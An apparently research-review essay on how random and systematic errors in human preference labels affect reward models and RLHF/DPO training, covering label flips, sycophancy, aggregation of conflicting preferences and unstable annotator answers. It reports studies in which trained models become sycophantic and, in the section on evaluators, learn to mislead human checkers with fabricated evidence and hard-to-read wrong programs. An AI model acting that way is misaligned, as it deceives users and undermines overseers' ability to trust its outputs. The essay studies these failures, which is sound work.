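These percentages overstate how well the models hold up, because guessing already gives an accuracy of 50%. If a model's peak accuracy is 70%, keeping nine tenths of it leaves 63%, which is a loss of about a third of its advantage over guessing. Keeping 78.9% would leave about 55%, which is little better than guessing. I would call the results for UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena robust, but not the result for Llama2-7B on HH-RLHF.

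Shen and colleagues also tested the models on RewardBench, a public set of response pairs with known better answers. Scores for ordinary chat and safety held steady until about 40% of the training labels were wrong. Most of the models did too poorly on the harder chat and reasoning pairs from the start for a decline to show.

Confidence fell much sooner than accuracy. As the flip rate rose, the probability that a model gave to the better response moved towards 0.5. Pairwise accuracy does not reflect this, since a probability of 0.55 counts as correct just as 0.95 does. On UltraFeedback, the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy even shrank, from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% flipped. This improvement means little, because a model that always gave 0.5 would have no gap.

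Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, also found that label noise in HH-RLHF reduced confidence more than accuracy. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels lowered the accuracy of DeBERTa, a small language model, by only 0.9 points. But flipping 16% halved its average reward gap, and flipping 33% halved that of the larger Gemma-2-2B. The same number of errors did far more damage when they were concentrated on the closest pairs than when they were random.

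Even best-of-N, which uses only the reward model's ranking of responses, lost some of its benefit. Wu used the corrupted reward models to choose among up to 64 responses, then scored the chosen responses with the model trained on the original labels. The gain shrank as the flip rate rose and vanished at 50%, although every corrupted model's scores for its own choices rose with N. Some of the shrinkage may come from ordinary variation between training runs, because the test counts any departure from the single scoring model as a loss.

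### Random ratings in HelpSteer2

A more recent test used a stronger model and graded labels. Annotators of HelpSteer2 rate each pair of responses on seven levels, from −3 (the first response is much worse) to +3 (much better). Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, replaced a share of these ratings with random ones and trained Llama-3.1-8B as a reward model. Their loss uses the strength of each rating but does not correct for errors. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench.

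| Ratings replaced | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.941 | 0.728 | 0.897 | 0.804 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.930 | 0.678 | 0.885 | 0.722 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.894 | 0.636 | 0.878 | 0.619 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.872 | 0.548 | 0.743 | 0.724 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.542 | 0.441 | 0.480 | 0.668 |

At 25%, the average fell by about four points. Reasoning fell most, by eight points, and hard chat fell by five, while ordinary chat and safety barely changed. On RM-Bench, a second public test, the average didn't fall.

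The corruption was milder than it looks from the percentage of ratings replaced. A random rating has three chances in seven of favouring the wrong response and one in seven of being a tie, so replacing 25% of the ratings reverses only about 11% of them. This loses about as much information about which response is better as flipping 12.5% of the ratings would. By the same measure, 75% random ratings are equivalent to 37.5% flips, and the model trained on them still averaged 0.722.

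The drop at 25% may also be partly due to chance, since each figure comes from a single training run. In a separate test, Afsharrad and colleagues randomly moved ratings up or down one level, which can create or break a tie but never reverses a preference. Reasoning scores ranged from 0.726 to 0.881, depending on how many ratings they moved. Given that range, an eight-point drop in one category is weak evidence of harm, but the steady fall in the average as random ratings increase is harder to dismiss.

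### Why random errors average out

Theory predicts this kind of tolerance. Random flips below one half preserve the order of each pair, which for Sun and colleagues is often enough, and mainly weaken the signal. When training starts from equal scores, every label pulls on the gap with a force of ½. A share 1 − ε of the labels pulls the way the annotator intended and a share ε pulls the other way, so the average pull is

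(1 − ε)/2 − ε/2 = (1 − 2ε)/2.

When 30% of labels are flipped, the first training steps point on average in the same direction as with clean labels, but they are 40% as long.

More labels make the average vote more reliable. Suppose annotators favour the better output in 70% of their votes on some type of pair. Flipping 30% of the labels at random lowers that share to 58%. A majority would then favour the worse output about 4% of the time with 100 labels, and practically never with 1,000. At a flip rate of 45%, the share is 52%, and even 1,000 labels would give the wrong majority about one time in ten. This fits the curve that Gao and colleagues found, which is gentle at first and steep at the end.

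Real datasets seldom contain more than one label for the same pair, so the averaging happens across pairs that share a feature. If many pairs contain one answer that ignores the question, the network can learn that such answers are worse, even when some of the labels are wrong.

Many datasets also contain more labels than reward models need. Shen and colleagues found that reward models needed only 10 to 25% of HH-RLHF to reach 95% of their full accuracy. By the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule, a dataset with 30% of its labels flipped is as informative as a clean one about 16% of its size, so the models should have kept roughly 95% of their accuracy, but they kept 79 to 93%. Averaging therefore explains much of the tolerance to noise but not all of the lost accuracy, and memorised wrong labels may account for some of the rest. SafeRLHF has fewer surplus labels, since models needed at least half of it to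 reach 95% of their full accuracy.

The argument also depends on errors being unrelated to the outputs' content. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, note that plain DPO learns the right direction when label flips are independent of the outputs' features and the comparisons are symmetrically distributed. Flips that depend on those features can make DPO learn the wrong direction, even if they affect only a minority of labels.

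### What plain DPO loses

Newer experiments with DPO measure the effect of randomly flipped labels. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons and used a reward model to compare its answers with those of the same model trained on the unflipped labels. *TUR-DPO* (2026) reports win rates on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports the pairwise accuracy of Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues. The table shows the results for plain DPO, in per cent.

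| Measure | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against DPO on unflipped labels | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | – |
| Win rate on school maths | 58.7 | 56.2 | 47.6 | 42.1 | – |
| Pairwise accuracy on dialogues | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |

Each additional ten percentage points of flipped labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points, as in the Google study, but with 30% of labels flipped, both win rates had fallen by about 16 points. Pairwise accuracy fell by only five points over the same range. The models and tasks differ, but this suggests that accuracy understates the decline that users of a trained policy would notice. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) likewise reports that flipping 20% of the labels reduced plain DPO's win rate by 8.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions.

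How these results apply to ordinary annotation depends on its real flip rate. Shen and colleagues cite 73% agreement between annotators of general instructions. If random flips caused all the disagreement, each annotator would have a flip rate of about 16%, and interpolating in the table gives a loss of about seven points of win rate. The true flip rate would be lower if annotators honestly disagreed over some close pairs. Errors already in the original labels also complicate the estimate.

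When Luo and colleagues gave rDPO, a loss designed for noisy labels, the true flip rate, it recovered 3.5 of the lost points at 10% flips and 5.5 at 30%. PLC-DPO and Luo and colleagues' own method, which gives less weight to labels that the model strongly contradicts, did better. At every flip rate, both beat plain DPO trained on the unflipped labels, winning 53 to 55% of comparisons.

These results are weaker evidence for correcting labels than they appear, because both methods also beat plain DPO when no one had added flipped labels. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance would predict, yet its win rate was as high as that of the more selective method. Much of the advantage must therefore come from something other than finding the reversed labels, perhaps from fitting all the labels less tightly.

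Errors did much more harm when they followed a pattern. In *Learning Where It Matters*, flipping 10% of the preference labels at random lowered plain DPO's accuracy by one point, while flipping the same share in a way tied to answer length lowered it from 63.3% to 51.7%, barely better than guessing.

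## The view that systematic bias does the damage

Those who hold that systematic bias causes the damage see the harm from label flips tied to answer length as typical, and think the direction of errors matters more than their number. Extra labels compensate for random flips, but they only reinforce a shared bias in the reward model. Optimizing against the reward model then adds to the harm, because it searches for high-scoring outputs, including those that annotators overrate.

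### Length, tone and agreement

The best-documented bias is towards longer answers, with a coefficient of about 0.25 in Chatbot Arena votes. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that crowdworkers also rated longer answers higher, until the text became repetitive.

Hosking and colleagues mainly found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors when answers sounded confident. They told several language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and asked crowdworkers to mark errors, with Wikipedia or Google to help. The crowdworkers found errors in 2.2% of the assertive answers and 7.1% of the cautious ones. When the researchers checked a sample themselves, they found errors in 24.6% of the assertive answers and 12.5% of the cautious ones. The sample held only about 60 answers in each style, so chance may explain part of the reversal,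 but the crowdworkers' underestimate was still about four times as large for assertive answers.

Sycophancy is agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. They then predicted the human labels from these features with a logistic model, which was about as accurate as a large reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors. But truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

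Agreeing with the user is often the right response. To separate those cases from the rest, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one. Community Alignment is a dataset of comparisons by annotators in five countries.

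| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested moral claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that annotators have no general taste for flattery, and the first two columns support this. The last column is more worrying for anyone training on Chatbot Arena votes, where the lean towards agreement is largest on moral claims that deserve a challenge. These gaps don't control for other qualities of the answers, so some preferred answers may simply have been better written.

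### How a small bias grows under optimization

Even a six-point lean among annotators can do harm. Suppose a user states a false belief on a difficult topic, and the model can either agree or correct the user. Annotators respond to two features of an answer, its correctness and its agreement with the user. Because the topic is difficult, correctness adds only 0.10 to the reward they perceive. Agreement adds 0.24, which by itself would raise an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to 56%, about the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for one feature. Before training, the model agrees 20% of the time.

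1. The agreeing answer has an advantage of 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.14, so it wins σ(0.14) = 53.5% of the votes. Without the bias it would win σ(−0.10) = 47.5%. The bias has changed six votes in a hundred.
2. A reward model that fits these votes learns a gap of log(0.535/0.465) = 0.14 in favour of agreement.
3. Training with a penalty of weight β multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.14/β). The odds start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. With β = 0.1 they rise to 1.01, and with β = 0.05 to 4.1.

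The table gives the resulting share of agreeing answers, next to what unbiased annotators would have produced with and without random flips.

| Labels | Votes for agreeing | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 47.5% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| No bias, 20% random flips | 48.5% | 19% | 12% | 7% |
| Bias towards agreement | 53.5% | 22% | 50% | 80% |

Random flips that reverse 20 labels in a hundred slow the model's improvement, but a systematic bias that changes six labels in a hundred makes the model worse. The model gets worse still as developers optimize harder against the biased labels.

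The bias does even more damage under best-of-N, because only the order of the scores matters. If every agreeing answer scores even slightly above every correction, best-of-N returns an agreeing answer whenever the sample contains one. That happens 59% of the time with four samples and 97% with sixteen.

The same bias does little harm on an easier topic. If correctness adds 1.0 to the perceived reward, the agreeing answer gets only 32% of the votes, and training with β = 0.1 almost eliminates that answer. The bias is therefore harmful on questions where annotators struggle to tell which answer is correct.

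Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this. Let M₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and M₀ the same average over its corrections. In effect, they showed that training multiplies the odds of agreement by M₁/M₀. If the starting model never agrees with false beliefs, there is nothing to amplify. The exponential weights the highest scores most heavily, so when β is small, a few overrated answers can decide the outcome. Suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time, all corrections score 0, and 99% of agreeing answers score −0.1 while the other 1% score 1. Agreement scores lower on average, and with β = 1 training makes it slightly rarer. With β = 0.1, training raises it to 98%.

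### Sycophancy in reward models and trained models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models lean towards agreeing with the user. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion or an objection from the user, then generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each prompt and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30 to 40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N chose agreeing answers more often on those prompts and less often on the others. This was a real test of whether the lean predicts the effect of best-of-N, because the lean was measured on one model's answers and the best-of-N samples came from another's. The experiment doesn't identify the cause of the lean, which could be biased labels but could also be gaps in the reward model's factual knowledge.

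This split between prompts may help explain why optimization had mixed effects in the older experiments of Sharma and colleagues. Best-of-N sampling with the reward model behind Claude 2 made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer, while reinforcement learning made its feedback more flattering and its answers more likely to repeat users' mistakes. On a set of 266 common misconceptions, the same reward model scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Adding an explanation to the correction helped a great deal, although the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Each endorsement was the best of 4,096 attempts, so these figures are results from a stress test, not estimates for everyday answers.

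Sycophancy has remained common, and the 2025 GPT-4o episode brought it to public notice. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a test of seven model families in which a user's stated opinion led the models to agree with a wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average. Labels can't be the whole cause, because inappropriate agreement rose by seven points across 14 models when Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile before the question, with no change in training.

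### Training that made evaluators worse

Reward models are used in place of human raters, and a policy might exploit their mistakes in ways that any person would notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice this exploitation.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. They trained one version with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, and another with a reward model based on human judgments of similar arguments. They trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly rely on a few simple tests. They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge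 outputs from before and after training, with bonuses for accuracy. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the students had ten minutes per program.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
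| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs became hardly any more correct. In the second row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so the evaluators had not become lazier. The trained model fabricated more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

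Training on true correctness instead improved the models and misled evaluators far less, so the flaws in the reward were responsible. But the experiment didn't include a reward with the same amount of random error, so it can't show whether the harm came from the direction of the errors or their number. The models were also small and the time limits tight, and evaluators with more time or better tools might not have been misled. The result still undermines the common safeguard of having people check a trained model. If they share the weaknesses of those who labelled its data, their approval can rise while the answers get no better.

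### When the model's own outputs shape the labels

Preference data can contain a bias that no annotator has. The outputs that annotators compare usually come from the model being trained. If its better answers also share some unwanted trait, annotators who pick the better answers also pick the trait, and the labels don't show which of the two they wanted.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, deliberately built such a model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", about half its answers were good and mentioned "AI", while the rest were worse and didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers had similar content, it preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time. Yet in 41% of the preference pairs only the chosen answer contained the word, and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. With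 human annotators, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

Reinforcement learning and DPO both raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%. Best-of-16 raised it from 20% to 60%. When Hahm and colleagues made the two kinds of answer equally good, the share didn't grow, but a slight difference in quality tripled it, from 11% to 33%. The biased reward signal had a weaker effect on models that had no such link between quality and the word, raising the share from 10% to 21% in Qwen3-4B and from 11% to 15% in Llama-3.2-3B.

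These labels contain hardly any mistakes by the annotators' own standard, so a correction for flipped labels has almost nothing to correct. However, the researchers created the correlation deliberately, and they don't settle whether it arises in ordinary training.

### When a slightly wrong model of people is badly wrong

In statistical terms, a biased annotator is one whom the Bradley-Terry model describes wrongly. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how much a slightly wrong model of people can distort the reward that a learner infers from demonstrations, which are records of what a person does. They measured the model's error by its KL divergence, the average log ratio between the probabilities that the real person and the assumed one give to the real person's actions.

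Hong and colleagues' first theorem shows that even a tiny error in the assumed model of a person can make the inferred reward badly wrong. For any model, any dataset of continuous actions and any tolerance above zero, there is a possible person who stays within that tolerance of the model in every situation and was more likely to take the recorded actions than any others. The reward inferred for this person still has a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. The proof constructs the person by changing the model's probabilities only at the exact actions in the dataset. People's biases don't work that way, and Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice.

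The second theorem rules such cases out by assuming that the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, with curvature of at least c. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

Halving the divergence between the human model and the real person halves the bound on the reward error. A small mistake in the model can cause a large reward error only if c is tiny, which means that behaviour hardly changes when the reward does. In simulations, and in a landing game with data from ten people, the reward error shrank steadily as the model came closer to the real person.

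The same reasoning applies to comparisons. The curvature of the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood at a gap of h is σ(h)(1 − σ(h)), which is 0.25 for a tie but only 0.045 at a gap of 3. A bias that adds three percentage points to the winner's share moves a tie to a gap of 0.12, and a gap of 3 to about 4.03. The same bias in the votes therefore distorts wide gaps much more than narrow ones.

None of this bounds a trained policy's behavior. Hong and colleagues measured error in the reward rather than in performance because some environments magnify small disagreements between rewards. Strong optimization can also magnify them. In the false-belief example, a reward error of 0.24 raised agreement from 3% to 80%.

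### A bias that nobody has measured

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators' working conditions could produce a bias too. Annotators who spend their days with distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If many of them work under the same conditions, their preferences would shift together, and checks of annotator agreement would miss the bias.

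If a fifth of the labels come from annotators under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer comforting answers, the overall vote for those answers rises from 50% to 53%. That is a reward shift of 0.12, which with β = 0.05 would multiply the odds of a comforting answer by 11. Correlation between annotators' errors doesn't change this shift, but it makes the estimate less precise. With teams of 200 and a within-team correlation of 0.1, 1,000 annotators provide as much information as 48 independent ones.

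Rater state bias is still a hypothesis, and all these inputs are illustrative. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers review violent or abusive posts, and there is little from preference labelling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose an audit to check whether models offer unusually quick and unconditional validation on prompts about grief or loneliness but not on neutral ones. Their pilot, which is planned but has no results yet, would compare three training stages of one open model, Tülu 3 8B, on 200 prompts. Even a positive result would validate the measurements without showing that annotators' strain was the cause. Testing the most direct prediction, that a taste for validation grows with exposure to distressing content, requires records that only AI companies and their contractors hold.

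### Removing a bias that has a name

The main reply to this view is that a known bias is easier to remove than it looks. In the example of the false belief, subtracting 0.24 from the score of every agreeing answer would bring agreement back down to 3%. LMSYS made a similar correction by adding a term for length to its Bradley-Terry model. There is also evidence that wrong assumptions about people do more harm than their biases. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various irrational habits, such as short-sightedness, and inferred their rewards from their behaviour. Which habit they had mattered much less than whether the learner knew about it or wrongly assumed ordinary random error.

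Developers can also change how they collect labels. The near-zero gap in Community Alignment suggests that a lean towards agreement isn't inevitable, although that dataset differs from the others in its annotators, prompts and instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing preference data by type of claim and reweighting the parts that need correction. They haven't tested whether this produces a less sycophantic model.

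Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest change to the trained policy that stops sycophancy from rising, which is a penalty on agreement with false beliefs. In the example, the penalty would be 0.14, the whole learned advantage of agreeing. That would return the model to its original 20%, whereas unbiased labels would have brought it down to 3%. They didn't train a model with the penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

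Any such correction requires information beyond the labels. A vote of 53.5% for the agreeing answer doesn't show whether annotators are flattering the user or have a good reason to prefer it. To apply the penalty, developers must know which beliefs are false and detect agreement reliably, even when a model implies it by omission. Sharma and colleagues tried the simpler remedy of including a request for truthful answers in the dialogue that the reward model scores. This reduced sycophancy, but much less than an ideal reward model that always preferred the truth did.

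The reply is weakest for biases that no one has identified. Hahm and colleagues tried three reward-modelling methods intended to resist unknown flaws in preference data. Under reinforcement learning, two methods held the share of answers containing "AI" to 59% and 67%, but the trained models won only 64% and 70% of comparisons with the starting model. With the third method, the share reached 100% and the trained model won more than 90% of comparisons. Detection also worked poorly in an experiment by Wen and colleagues. A probe of a model's internal activations had been almost perfect at spotting flaws that other researchers had planted in programs, but it did little better than guessing on the flawed programs that ordinary training had produced.

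## The view that annotators often have no single preference to recover

A biased label departs from the preference it should have recorded. In the example of the false belief, that preference is easy to identify because the user is better off with the truth. Many prompts offer no such standard. One form of the view is that people hold real preferences that conflict, as when one reader wants a short answer and another a long one. The other is that some of their answers express no stable preference, as when the same reader would choose differently tomorrow.

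### People who want different things

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that influences a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator followed. They proved that a single Bradley-Terry reward fitted to labels from mixed contexts ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating another option in the pool.

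The theorem holds because, once training has converged, an option's predicted wins, summed over all its opponents, equal its actual wins. Predicted wins rise with an option's score, so an option with more actual wins must have a higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give any option any score.

An example adapted from theirs shows what can go wrong. Students ask an AI adviser how to pay for college, and 80% of them come from wealthier families. The adviser can describe merit scholarships (A), the Pell Grant, which is US federal aid for low-income students (B), or student loans (C). Each student always picks whichever of two answers is more useful to them.

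| Answer | Usefulness to the wealthier 80% | Usefulness to the poorer 20% | Average usefulness | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, scholarships | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.80 |
| B, Pell Grant | 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 0.60 |
| C, loans | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

A beats B in 80% of comparisons and C in 80%, while B always beats C. The fitted rewards are about 2.6 for A, 1.9 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks A first even though B is more useful on average. With β = 0.1, training would multiply the odds of A over B by more than 1,000.

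Collecting more labels would not help, because the labels don't record how much each student cares. If the Pell Grant were worth 3 to the poorer students instead of 10, every label would stay the same, but A would have the highest average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility. The two rankings do agree when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option.

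Some randomness in people's choices would actually help here. If the students followed the Bradley-Terry model, the wealthier ones would choose A over B only 73% of the time, since the difference matters little to them, and A's share of the vote would fall from 80% to 58%. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a bound for this case. The highest average utility is at most

[(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))]²

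times that of the Borda winner, where k is the log-odds of a vote when two utilities are as far apart as possible. The factor is about 1.2 at k = 1 and 6.4 at k = 5, and it grows without limit as votes become more predictable.

The Borda winner also depends on which other options are in the pool. If the adviser produced four versions of the loan answer instead of one, B's count would rise to 0.84 while A's stayed at 0.80, and B would win without any student changing their mind. The rule can also go against the majority. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three of five people rank blue above red above green, and two rank red above green above blue. Red wins with 7 pairwise victories to blue's 6, although most people put blue first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a tendency to favour consensus options, which might explain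 why some chatbots give bland answers. Favouring consensus is not always a fault, since a rule that followed the strongest feelings would give extremists more influence.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on HH-RLHF, where the hidden context is known. Annotators picked the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into harmful answers. This problem can arise even if no annotator makes a mistake. Training only on the harmlessness labels cut the rate to 4%, but that model judged helpfulness no better than chance. The researchers then trained a model to give each answer a range of scores, and ranked answers by the low end of the range. This cut the rate from 25% to 13% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness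 by only two points.

### How common real disagreement is

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference.

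These rates alone don't show that people want different things. Suppose everyone had the same reward function and the two responses in every pair differed in reward by 2. Each annotator would pick the better response 88% of the time, and four annotators would still disagree on 40% of pairs.

The causes of disagreement are evidence that annotators' preferences really differ. Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements into ten categories, and several could apply to the same pair. Length played a part in 38% of the disagreements they read in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting played a part in 20% and 32%, and prompts with more than one reasonable reading in 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, contributed to only 14% and 24%. Overall, they attribute more than three quarters of the disagreements to factors such as length, complexity and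 unclear prompts.

The researchers inferred these causes by reading the pairs, without asking the annotators. Three researchers coded the same samples and reached only moderate agreement (a kappa of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect). The categories also can't separate someone who wants more detail from someone with a bias toward treating length as a sign of quality. The study makes a good case that much disagreement has a reason, but a weaker case that the reason is always a preference worth respecting.

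Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between a reward model's scores for two responses identified pairs on which annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. It did slightly worse than guessing, even when training used every annotator's label instead of the majority's. Methods that treat a small gap as a sign of an unreliable label will therefore miss many contested pairs. Models that predicted a distribution of scores did better, but given one contested and one agreed pair, the best of them picked out the contested one only about 65% of the time.

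The obvious remedy is to stop fitting one reward to everyone. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, proved guarantees for learning a reward for each person or for each cluster of similar people. Clustering gives each model more data but fits each person less closely. Developers who still need one policy must then combine the rewards by an explicit rule, and annotators may exaggerate to sway the result. Park and colleagues propose charging annotators so that honesty is their best strategy, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes another proposal that limits manipulation by taking medians.

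Individual rewards have so far brought little improvement in practice. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people from 75 countries write their own prompts and score answers from 21 language models. No model suited everyone, and in the US sample even the most popular one would be a person's first choice only 45% of the time when shown with three others. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of these people two years later and found that 92% still agreed with what they had written about how AI should behave.

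The returning participants compared four versions of Llama 3.1 without knowing which was which. They preferred the first response from the version trained on their own ratings in 31.8% of trials, the version trained on everyone's ratings in 28.5%, the original model in 22.0%, and a version with personal details in its prompt in 17.7%. Most of the benefit of training therefore came from preferences people had in common. The personalised version was trained on only about 46 ratings per person, so more data or another method might widen its lead over the shared version. Still, these results make it hard to argue that conflicting preferences leave little for a shared reward to learn.

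If preferences really conflict, "label error" has no meaning until someone decides whose preference counts or how to combine them. A poorer student's vote for the Pell Grant correctly records what that student wants, and it counts as an error only if the method assumes one reward for everyone. Correcting for random flips can then do damage. Suppose developers see that 80% of labels favour A over B, assume the other 20% are flips, and use rDPO with ε = 0.2. The corrected share for A becomes 100%, its reward gap over B has no limit, and the only evidence of what the students who need the grant prefer is removed.

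### Answers without a stable preference behind them

People also answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many respondents gave nearly unrelated answers when interviewers repeated the same political questions later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argue that preference data contain many such answers, especially on questions about values. (Choice blindness, in which people defend a choice they never made, raises a similar doubt.) They distinguish four types of response:

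- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference. Developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference is one that the annotator forms on the spot from whatever stands out. It carries some information, but may not hold when the wording or context changes.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as confusing instructions or an annotator who doesn't read the answer. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the annotators.
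- A genuine preference stays the same over time and across wordings, and is the proper material for training.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers by searching two datasets for cases in which one person had rated similar prompts. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. For the other dataset, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts. In that dataset, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent.

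In 44 of the inconsistent pairs in PRISM, the prompt, response and model were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues read these pairs and assigned each to a type.

| Type | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 47, 1 |
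| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply that agrees with a political statement | 63, 85 |

The greeting is a striking example because it is hard to think of a preference that could produce all three scores. The paper's wider claims need more caution.

### Testing the inconsistency evidence

The 44 cases can't show how common each type is in preference data, since Ghafouri and colleagues looked only at scores that were already far apart. The classification is also partly circular. They called an answer a non-attitude when they could see no plausible basis for a preference, and greetings and thanks fit that description almost by definition. They put all 18 cases with such content in that category. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently, and that very unstable preferences can look the same as no preference.

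Some of the scores may have a simpler explanation. PRISM participants rated each answer with a slider that showed no number, and Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues concede that this adds noise to each person's ratings. Four of the examples printed by Ghafouri and colleagues include a score of exactly 50, which could come from participants leaving the slider in the middle.

The paired prompts were also only similar, not identical. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had the same response, and a different response may deserve a different score. An appendix gives 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933, or 55%, at the same similarity threshold, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. PRISM participants scored up to four answers to each opening prompt, so the larger count may include different answers to the same prompt.

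The 673 pairs of ratings in PluriHarms cover only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven differ in substance. For example, one prompt is about how a school records grades, while its partner is about pupils' personal details. On the three pairs of prompts they judged equivalent, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points. A stricter definition of inconsistency counts only differences above 30 points on equivalent prompts and clear reversals of the expected order on the others. Under that definition, the number of inconsistent pairs of ratings falls from 240 to 78, or 12% of the total.

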